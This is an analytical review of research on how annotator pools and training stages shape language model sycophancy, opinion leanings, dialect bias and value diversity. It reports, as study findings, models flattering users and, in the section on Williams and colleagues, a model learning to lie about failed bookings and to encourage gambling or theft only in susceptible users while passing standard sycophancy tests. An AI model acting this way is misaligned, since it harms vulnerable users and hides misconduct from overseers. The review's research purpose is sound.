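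In one check, they repeated part of the analysis with only Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, where Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers. If the mix of countries had produced the small gaps, the gaps in this subset should have been closer to those in Anthropic's data. For valid factual claims, the gap among American annotators was 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for all five countries and 14.5 in Anthropic's data. For contested factual claims, it was −4.4, compared with 1.1 and 9.8.

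Recruiting in five countries is therefore probably not the main explanation. The prompts, answers, instructions or kind of Americans who took part may matter more. These Americans also did not consistently penalise false agreement, since they favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points. That figure is uncertain because its 375 pairs come from about 125 choices.

There is also some evidence that a varied pool can favour validation. *ELEPHANT* found that people prefer emotional validation, and 946 of the 1,404 requests for advice behind this finding came from PRISM, whose varied participants rated answers to their own messages. The result combines PRISM with two other datasets, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was among PRISM's participants alone.

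### Sycophancy from other stages

A better annotator pool can improve only the effect of preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that effect in three families of small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how far its advice protects the user's self-image. The table averages their results over the three families.

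| Test | Pretrained | After supervised tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training. Having a wider range of people compare answers would not change the example answers used in supervised tuning.

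Yang and colleagues' results do not rule out preference data as a cause of sycophancy in general. One model family, OLMo 3, used an AI judge for some of its preference pairs, so its results are weak evidence about human annotators. After supervised tuning, one model already sided with the user 92% of the time, so it had little room to get worse. Other developers may also optimise harder on preference data.

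Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the training stage at which sycophancy arises depends on the behaviour. Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable speaker. But pretrained models largely kept their answer when a user merely objected, while every model with further training gave way more often. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, pretrained models gave way most. The difference may come from the objections, which escalated to reasons and citations in Yang and colleagues' test but included no argument in Yao and colleagues' test.

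Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified two more sources of sycophancy that involve no human annotators. They trained a small Llama model against AI judges that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% when the judges rewarded the opposite qualities. They had picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect. Of 20 picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

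The other source was personalisation. Giving 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles described invented people in more detail than a real chatbot might have about its users, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

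### When two users in a hundred are enough

A model that knows something about its users can also learn to treat some differently from others, and then the good judgment of the majority no longer protects the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round, it talked with users played by a language model, which also rated its answers. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

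When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, it told the user that a ticket booking had gone through when it had failed.

The researchers then made only some users susceptible, in a setting where people asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Only susceptible users approved when the model encouraged the habit. A short profile described each user, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The model also learned to do this when the profiles did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

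Suppose 98% of users like advice that discourages gambling, 2% like advice that encourages it, and each user gives +1 to advice they like and −1 to advice they don't. If a model must give everyone the same advice, discouraging gambling gets an average reward of 0.96 and encouraging it gets −0.96. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can get 1 from everyone by giving each group the advice it likes. The 98% don't offset the 2%, because the reward for an answer depends only on the person who asked. A larger user base wouldn't help, since 2% of a million users is still 20,000 people whose approval trains the model to encourage their gambling.

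Average scores can also hide harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues' models scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

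The evidence is limited because Williams and colleagues simulated their users and wrote the susceptibility into the simulation. They argue that it is enough for a small minority of real people to reward harmful answers in this way, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Paid annotators offer some protection against this problem. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. The protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversation themselves, as Anthropic's did, because their messages give the model clues about them.

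### Why a shared taste does not average out

Even a model that treats everyone alike can learn to flatter from a large pool. Let an annotator's lean towards agreement, in log-odds, be *b* + *d_i*, where *b* is the part that everyone shares and *d_i* is annotator *i*'s personal deviation from it. The average lean of *n* randomly chosen annotators is

$$\bar b_n = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

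The deviations average zero across the public, so their sum divided by *n* shrinks as the pool grows. The shared part stays the same.

Suppose *b* is 0.1, so people choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time on average, and the personal deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average lean of a random pool of 40 people typically differs from 0.1 by about 0.08, and about one such pool in ten would favour corrections by chance. With 4,000 people, the typical error is 0.008 and practically every pool favours agreement, so in this case a larger pool makes sycophancy more certain. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that agrees 20% of the time, the trained model would agree about 40% of the time.

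A more varied pool reduces sycophancy only if the people it adds have a different average lean. If half the public had a lean of 0.1 and the other half −0.3, a pool drawn only from the first half would favour agreement. A representative pool would have an average lean of −0.1, and a model trained on its choices would agree about 8% of the time. It is uncertain whether real groups differ that much. Anthropic's paid annotators and Chatbot Arena's volunteers are very different pools, yet both chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time when the answers differed.

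But the shared part can change with the situation. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 21.8 points when a user made a valid claim but seemed unwilling to hear criticism. When a user made an invalid claim but had invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so voters slightly preferred the answers that pushed back.

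## Whose opinions and dialects reward models and chatbots favour

Training can strengthen leanings other than agreement with the user. A chatbot may express some groups' political opinions more often than others', or understand one dialect better than another. Researchers have mostly studied these leanings in finished reward models and chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much the annotators contributed.

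### How to measure amplification

To find out whether training amplified a leaning, a researcher needs to compare its strength in the annotators' judgments, the reward model's scores and the trained model's answers. Suppose annotators prefer blunt answers 60% of the time, the reward model's scores imply 70%, and the trained model is blunt 90% of the time. The reward model then added 10 percentage points to the leaning, and later training added another 20. All three figures must come from the same questions, because people may like bluntness in a recipe but dislike it in medical advice. The researcher also needs to measure the reference model, since its own leanings carry over into the trained model.

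Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of people and reward models on five surface features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down again. Both answers in a pair had thus been rewritten and should differ mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted. Four open reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference comparisons called Skywork, scored the same pairs, and three commercial models served as AI judges.

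The models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and the reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The average correlation between the features and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward model therefore favoured features that people slightly disliked, which is worse than amplifying a preference people already had.

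The results for flattery were different. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but the AI judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced annotators with these judges might therefore end up with a more sycophantic model.

To tell whether reward models amplify human preferences, people and models must be compared on the same answer pairs. On test pairs, reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people who judged the same pairs chose lists about as often. Comparing the models with the training annotators instead would suggest strong amplification, because in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the list only 65.5% of the time when just one answer had one.

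The study's counting method can also exaggerate a preference. If 54% of people preferred the jargon answer in every pair, a reward model that had learned this perfectly would score that answer 0.16 points higher every time. Bharadwaj and colleagues count only which answer scores higher, so they would find that the model favoured jargon in 100% of pairs and a majority of three people did in 56%. Converting the score gap back into a probability gives 54%, so the model would not have amplified the preference. Their count is relevant to best-of-N, which ignores the size of the gap, but not to penalised training. The counting method cannot explain the results for vagueness, because it cannot turn people's dislike of a feature into a preference for it.

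Different people judged the test pairs and annotated the training data, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model against these reward models, so they could not measure the last stage. They showed that a developer can narrow the gap without hiring anyone. They had GPT-4o add a feature to rejected answers and trained the reward models further on the new pairs, which cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, though disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

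### Opinion surveys and the 99% figure

The best-known test of a chatbot's opinions uses survey questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, on subjects from abortion to automation. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, using this measure of match:

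$$\text{match}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_{\text{model}}(q),D_{\text{group}}(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right)$$

*Q* is the set of questions, *N_q* is the number of options in question *q*, and *D* is a distribution of answers over those options. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of answers needed to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting all the answers by one option, say from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", gives a distance of 1, and shifting them by two options gives a distance of 2. A match of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

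This measure rewards a model for spreading its answers. Suppose 40% of a group chooses the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth:

| Model's answers | Match with the group |
|---|---|
| Same proportions as the group | 1.00 |
| 25% on each option | 0.83 |
| Always the second option | 0.73 |
| Always the first option, the group's favourite | 0.67 |

A model that answers at random matches this group better than one that always gives the group's most common answer. So when a model's match with the group falls, its answers may have moved away from the group's, or it may only be giving the same answer more consistently.

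Santurkar and colleagues compared pretrained models with models tuned on human feedback. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, the pretrained davinci and the tuned text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
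| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The pretrained model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the tuned one to liberals and people on high incomes. But the tuned model matched every group in the table less well than the pretrained one did, including liberals, whose match fell least. The paper also names groups that all nine models matched poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

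On most questions, including one about approval of Joe Biden, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. To see whose opinions these were, the researchers sharpened each political group's answers until nearly all the weight fell on the group's most common answer. The model's answers were close to the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates, so the paper describes them as a near caricature of those groups.

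Santurkar and colleagues' results don't support their broad conclusion that this behaviour shows what RLHF, the dominant approach, does to models. They call the behaviour "quite unique" among the models they tested, and AI21's feedback-tuned model behaved much like the pretrained ones. Its match with liberals was 0.788 and with conservatives 0.780, compared with 0.786 and 0.800 for the pretrained j1-grande. The 99% figure describes one OpenAI model answering multiple-choice questions, so citing it as a property of RLHF generalises from a single case. Santurkar and colleagues also leave open whether multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary conversation.

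The 99% figure doesn't show amplification either. Strong optimisation could turn a modest majority among annotators into 99%, but nobody asked OpenAI's annotators the Pew questions, so we don't know how large any majority was. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the young, college-educated annotators of InstructGPT. They warn in a footnote that this doesn't reveal who annotated for OpenAI's commercial models, because the company had not published that information or the training data. The resemblance is also loose, since most of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were not American, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of what Filipino or Bangladeshi graduates think.

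Telling a model whose views to express helped only a little. When asked to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of one of 22 groups, most models moved closer to that group's views, but they still matched some groups better than others.

### Reward models' match with different groups

If annotators' opinions shape a chatbot, they should already show up in the reward model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied the survey method to seven open reward models, using four datasets with demographic labels: 493 of the Pew questions, the ratings in PRISM, and two collections of stereotypes. For each survey question, a reward model scored every possible answer, and a softmax function turned the scores into probabilities.

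The match with people depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. This range is weak evidence of differences in opinion, because the softmax depends on the scale of the scores. In the four-option example, a reward model that scores each option 0.3 points below the one before it has a match of 0.96 with the group. Multiplying all its scores by ten preserves the order of preference but lowers the match to 0.68. Elle used a different distance measure for PRISM, but the scale of the scores affects that one too.

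The seven reward models ranked the groups similarly from best to worst matched, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most on income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and only weakly on education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched groups with more extreme political views, and some religious groups, less well.

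These results point the opposite way from those for text-davinci-003, which was closest to well-educated liberals, and look more like those for the pretrained models in the earlier study. Nothing suggests that the annotators behind seven separate reward models were mostly Southerners without degrees, and one of the models, Starling, learned from GPT-4's rankings instead of annotators' comparisons. The pattern could come from a shared source such as pretraining text, or from the measure itself if members of some groups spread their answers more evenly.

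In the stereotype tests, some reward models often gave the highest score to the stereotyped answer, while others preferred an answer that declined to guess. All seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. Describing the target group in the prompt barely changed how closely the reward models matched that group, and most did better without the description.

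Two reward models with identical rankings can produce very different chatbots under a KL penalty, because the scale of the scores also matters. Elle's argument that they will produce the same trained model is true of best-of-N, but not in this case.

### Dialects

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and translated them into the dialect using grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had checked. A reward model is accurate on a pair if it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

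All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a person asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in standard English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

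In a second test, the researchers compared the reward models' scores for the two versions of the same text. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, in most cases by a large margin. They did so even when the user had written in African American Language, so training a chatbot to maximise these scores would push it to answer in standard English. It is less clear whether this is a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

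The translations weaken this evidence because they respell words, turning "about" into "abat" and "diversity" into "divusity". The speakers who checked the spelling rules rated the results only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5. A reward model that penalised misspellings would give the same result even if it had no bias against the dialect. Mire and colleagues also ran the second test on 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, mostly tweets. Six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These results are also inconclusive, because the texts had no prompts and are unlike chatbot answers.

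The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the rarity of the dialect in the training data. A classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American Language gave the public preference datasets average scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for dialect texts written by people. These scores measure the language of the prompts and answers, not the makeup of the annotator pool. Black annotators may well have judged answers in standard English, and a more varied pool comparing the same answers would leave the dialect just as rare. The researchers also did not ask speakers of the dialect to judge the translated pairs, and assumed that the preferred answer would stay the same after translation.

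Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, measured a dialect gap before and after tuning. They used transcripts of players from the United States, India and Nigeria in a game where one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. A model read each transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word. Pretrained models got about 5 to 8% right for all three groups. Supervised tuning raised accuracy for every group, but most for Americans. The table shows the gains in percentage points for two models built on Mistral 7B.

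| Supervised tuning | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Across the models, the accuracy gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference training then changed little. It significantly raised accuracy for American English in one of the two models and had no significant effect in the other. Most of the gap therefore came from training on example answers, not from preference comparisons.

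### Languages and national opinions

Supervised tuning also explains most of what Ryan and colleagues found for other languages. The Tülu 2 chat model was meant to be trained in English, but 13.1% of its example answers were in other languages, and its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse at answering questions in six of the nine. All four chat models in the study got worse at answering questions in Bengali, and only 71 of Tülu's examples were in that language.

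For national opinions, they used 245 survey questions that representative samples had answered in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They measured how much better a model's answers matched those of Americans than those of each other country. For Meta's Llama 2, the American advantage changed as follows:

| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
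| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The other three chat models showed similar trends. The American advantage over Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human annotators' preferences. The other three models learned from GPT-4's judgments and drifted toward American opinions after tuning, as Llama 2 Chat did, so the drift is not clear evidence that American annotators pass on their opinions. GPT-4's judgments might reflect the views of its own annotators, but that influence would be indirect, and OpenAI has not said who those annotators were. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference training, so the effect of human preferences on that model can't be isolated.

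The same study followed a bias in Starling's reward model into the chatbot trained on it. The researchers collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, only Morocco ranked above the United States. For the 21 countries that Gallup had also asked Americans about, the reward model's ranking closely matched the American public's, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for the 2023 poll and 0.93 for the 2017 poll.

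The chatbot trained on this reward model did not rank countries the same way. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries by the probability the chatbot assigned to each answer. This ranking had little in common with the reward model's but closely resembled those of Mistral and other models built on it. They suggest that preference training had little effect on such opinions because its prompts rarely raised them. Some influence could have gone unnoticed, because the probability of a written sentence isn't the same as what a chatbot would say when asked. Still, the case shows that a biased reward model does not always produce a chatbot with the same bias.

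### The largest group and the worst match

Models do not always agree best with the groups that contribute the most annotators, which suggests that pool size is not the main problem. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examines how four small models from Meta and Alibaba judged harmful posts in four datasets, and compares the models with the people who had labelled one of the datasets for offensiveness. The models were least like the largest group of these annotators, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

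The method compares profiles of scores rather than individual verdicts. The researchers scored each judgment by how badly it fit the model's own predictions, then summarised the spread of each person's scores in three numbers. They built a profile for the model in the same way, using only cases where its label matched nobody's, and called it the "ghost annotator". They then calculated the share of each demographic group that was among the quarter of people closest to the ghost annotator. For a group that was no closer or further than average, that share would be 25%.

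When the model's profile came from one of the other three datasets, about 21 to 22% of the young men from sub-Saharan Africa were in the closest quarter, compared with 28 to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. These differences are small. Chance alone typically moves the figure for a group of 169 by about 3 points either way, and the men's share was the lowest of ten groups. The researchers take the nearly identical results for all four models as a sign of robustness, but every comparison involved the same people. When the profile came from the offensiveness dataset itself, the results differed between models, with 13% of these men in the closest quarter for one of Meta's models and 27% for the other.

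Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more annotators from a group isn't enough to align a model with it, but their data can't support this because the 169 men labelled a test set and had no part in training the models. The study better supports a weaker claim, that small models from two companies can have similar profiles. They suggest the cause is pretraining text, in which African views of what is offensive may be rare. This is plausible but untested, since they examined only models that had already been through later training.

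### From a finished model back to its annotators

An audit can establish that a model has a leaning, and it can warn the people whom the leaning puts at a disadvantage. It can't identify the annotators, because very different pools can lead to the same model. Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot chooses view A over view B 78% of the time. If the reward model reproduces the annotators' choices exactly and training reaches its optimum, any of these histories would produce that result:

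| Annotators who choose A | Reference model gives A | β |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 70% | 1 |
| 50% | 78% | Any value |
| 40% | 84% | 1 |

In the first row, the leaning comes entirely from the annotators. In the second, optimisation amplifies a mild preference. In the fourth, the annotators are evenly divided and the leaning comes entirely from the reference model. In the last, the chatbot prefers A although most annotators prefer B, so a developer would be wrong to blame the annotators for its preference.

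Auditing a model at several stages of training can rule out some explanations of where its bias came from. Ryan and colleagues tested models before and after supervised tuning and showed that most of the dialect gap arose before preference training. Comparing models from different developers helps less, because companies with separate annotator pools may still share pretraining text or an AI judge, or recruit similar annotators.

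A developer could put an audit's questions to its own annotators to see whether their views resemble the chatbot's. But to find out whether other annotators would have led to a different chatbot, a researcher would have to train on another group's judgments while keeping the reference model and β fixed.

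## Experiments that train the same model on different people's judgments

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to running that experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five answers to prompts about gender. Participants used a five-point scale to rate each answer on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This gave 27,375 ratings in total, but only 5,475 for each quality.

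One small model with no safety filtering, Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, wrote all 1,761 answers. For some of them, it was instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy, as a Republican voter, or with a focus on empathy or equality, so the answers expressed a range of views. All the groups rated answers from this same collection.

### What changed when the annotators changed

The groups rated answers differently, but the differences are smaller than they appear in the summary figures. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, based on an odds ratio of 0.82. At that ratio, if half of women would call an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. If the rate among liberals and White participants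 were 50%, it would be 56% among conservatives and 59% among Black participants.

The researchers then trained seven open models with DPO, each time using only one group's ratings. They used the same number of ratings for both sides of each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave a yes-or-no judgment of their emotional awareness.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | First group's models minus second's |
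|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The two sides were meant to differ only in their annotators, so this is direct evidence that the make-up of an annotator pool can change a model's behaviour.

How much these gaps matter depends on the quality being rated. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, so the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of the effect of that training. Training on everybody's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083, and the gap between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half of that. Both gaps are between models trained on only one group's ratings,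 and no developer hires only men or only women. If the effect is proportional to the share of women in the pool, raising that share from half to three quarters would lower the toxicity score by about 0.009.

The gaps cannot come from some groups giving higher ratings on average, because DPO uses only the order in which people ranked the answers. Either the groups ranked the answers differently, or one group's rankings were noisier. For toxicity, noise is the less likely explanation, because women agreed with one another as much as men did (Krippendorff's α was 0.38 for both, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was weak in all six groups, with α between 0.33 and 0.44, so "women's preferences" here means an average over women who often disagreed with one another.

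### Better by whose standard

Ali and colleagues describe the higher emotional awareness of the models trained on liberals' and White participants' ratings as an improvement, but GPT-4o-mini scored it. If its scoring is closer to liberals' idea of emotional awareness than to conservatives', a model trained on liberals' ratings will score higher without serving anyone else better. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring of 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time on average, but that sample is too small to show whether its errors favour one group. The researchers did not ask conservatives to rate the answers of the liberals' and conservatives' models, so the study doesn't show whether conservatives preferred the model trained on their own ratings.

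The sample had 138 Black participants and 748 White ones, so each side of that comparison could have at most 690 ratings. A random draw of 690 ratings from the White participants would come from about 480 people. Even with equal numbers of ratings, the comparison therefore changes the size of the pool a little along with its make-up.

The gap's consistency across all seven models shows that it doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. But the models all learned from the same participants, and another 138 people might have produced a different gap. Suppose two groups have the same average lean towards some kind of answer, and personal deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier example of a shared taste. The average leans of random samples of 138 people from each group would typically differ by 0.06. If the reference model gives such answers half the time,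 the two trained models' rates would differ by about 1.5 percentage points with β at 1, and by about 15 points with β at 0.1. The researchers could have measured this chance gap by dividing one group at random and training on each half, but they report no such test.

Their supplement also reports how the trained models did on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Training on ratings of emotional awareness should not affect performance on these. For individual models, the copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by up to 3 percentage points, in both directions, but the average difference over the seven models was close to zero. A pooled gap of 4.6 points is thus unlikely to come only from randomness in training. Some of the models were weak, however, with three of the seven starting at 24 to 32% on questions where guessing would give 25%.

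### Five ways of handling disagreement

Each answer had about three ratings per quality, and in 85% of cases the ratings differed. Ali and colleagues used the toxicity ratings to build five training sets that treat this disagreement differently, and trained all seven models on each. The table shows how far the toxicity score fell. The researchers do not report the size of each set, so the sizes are estimates based on how they describe building them.

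| Training set | Ratings it contains | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every person's rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | About 260 | 0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting and consensus filtering weaken training by suppressing minority views. But the set with every rating is about three times as large as each of the next three and about 20 times as large as the set with only unanimous ratings, and more data would be expected to produce a larger effect whatever it contained. The researchers matched the amounts of data when they compared groups, but not in this comparison.

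The three middle rows are a fairer comparison, because each has one rating per answer. Averaging did much better than taking the most common rating, and almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging also erases disagreement, since an answer that one person rates 1 and another rates 5 gets a 3, the same as an answer that both consider neutral. If preserving disagreement were what helped, averaging should have done about as badly as taking the most common rating.

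A simpler explanation is that averaging reduces noise by using all three ratings. With three people and five options, the most common rating is often a matter of luck. When all three choose different options, or only two people rated the answer and they disagree, the "majority" is a random pick. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than one person's rating.

The outcome measure is also poorly suited to the conclusion. A fall in toxicity doesn't show that minority views survived, since some people in the minority will have thought an answer was fine when the others called it toxic. Testing whether a model had kept their view would have required checking whether it still gave answers they preferred.

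Other technical choices also changed the results more than the annotators' sex did. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, against 0.198 for two-category ratings, although the two-category version also left out neutral ratings and so had less data. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 when trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) lowered it by 0.020. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of answers to the same prompt against one another, so "group" doesn't refer to people. The difference between DPO and GRPO is four times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

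### When all the answers are alike

The instructions to answer as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality gave participants something to disagree about. Developers more often sample several answers from one or more models without such instructions. If those answers are too alike, annotators with different views can't express their differences in their judgments.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this is a common problem. The team, mostly at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and showed each person 20 of them, with four answers to choose from for each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer.

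Most prompts concerned one of two dimensions that explain much of the variation in values between people around the world. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Each person was scored from 0 to 1 on each dimension based on the answers they chose. The researchers then had 21 leading models write free-form answers to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the same dimensions.

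In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced answer and spread widely in every direction. The models' scores in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

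Part of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided between the two. Someone choosing at random among the three written answers would typically score 0.15 from the middle, so a population with no real differences would also have members in every corner. The models' scores are averages over all the prompts and vary less for that reason alone. But noise cannot explain why all 21 models lean the same way when the average person does not.

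The models' uniformity matters for training because annotators compare answers that the models write. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each model and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

Suppose 40% of a representative pool would choose a traditional answer whenever they saw one. If 15% of answer sets contain one, only 6% of all judgments can show that preference. In the other 85% of sets, these annotators choose among secular answers, perhaps for their length or clarity, and their data look much like everybody else's. A developer could therefore pay for a more varied pool and see little of that variety in the data.

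### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, instead of drawing four answers independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. If 40% of people prefer traditional answers, as in the earlier example, the share of judgments that record this preference would rise from 6% to 24%.

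To see how this affects training, they took the opening prompts from PRISM and compared three sets of answers: the original answers from 21 models, ordinary samples from one Llama model, and negatively correlated samples from that same model. For each of the four values (traditional, secular, survival and self-expression), they trained two Llama models to favour it, using supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO. They also tried putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training. They then measured how often the resulting answer expressed the value more than the original model's answer did. A result of 50% means no change.

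Results stayed close to 50% after training on either of the first two sources, but rose to around 70 to 90% with negatively correlated samples. One model with the new instruction was a better source of answers than 21 models without it, so developers cannot solve the problem of uniformity by using more models.

In all these training runs, GPT-4o, not a human annotator, picked the preferred answer in each pair according to the target value. GPT-4o also scored the trained models. The researchers used the same judge for both tasks so that its mistakes would not obscure the effect of the answers. In a check on 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from a set of answers when the judge always applies the same preference. It does not show what would happen with a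 mixed pool of people, whose disagreement would appear in the data but could still end in preference collapse.

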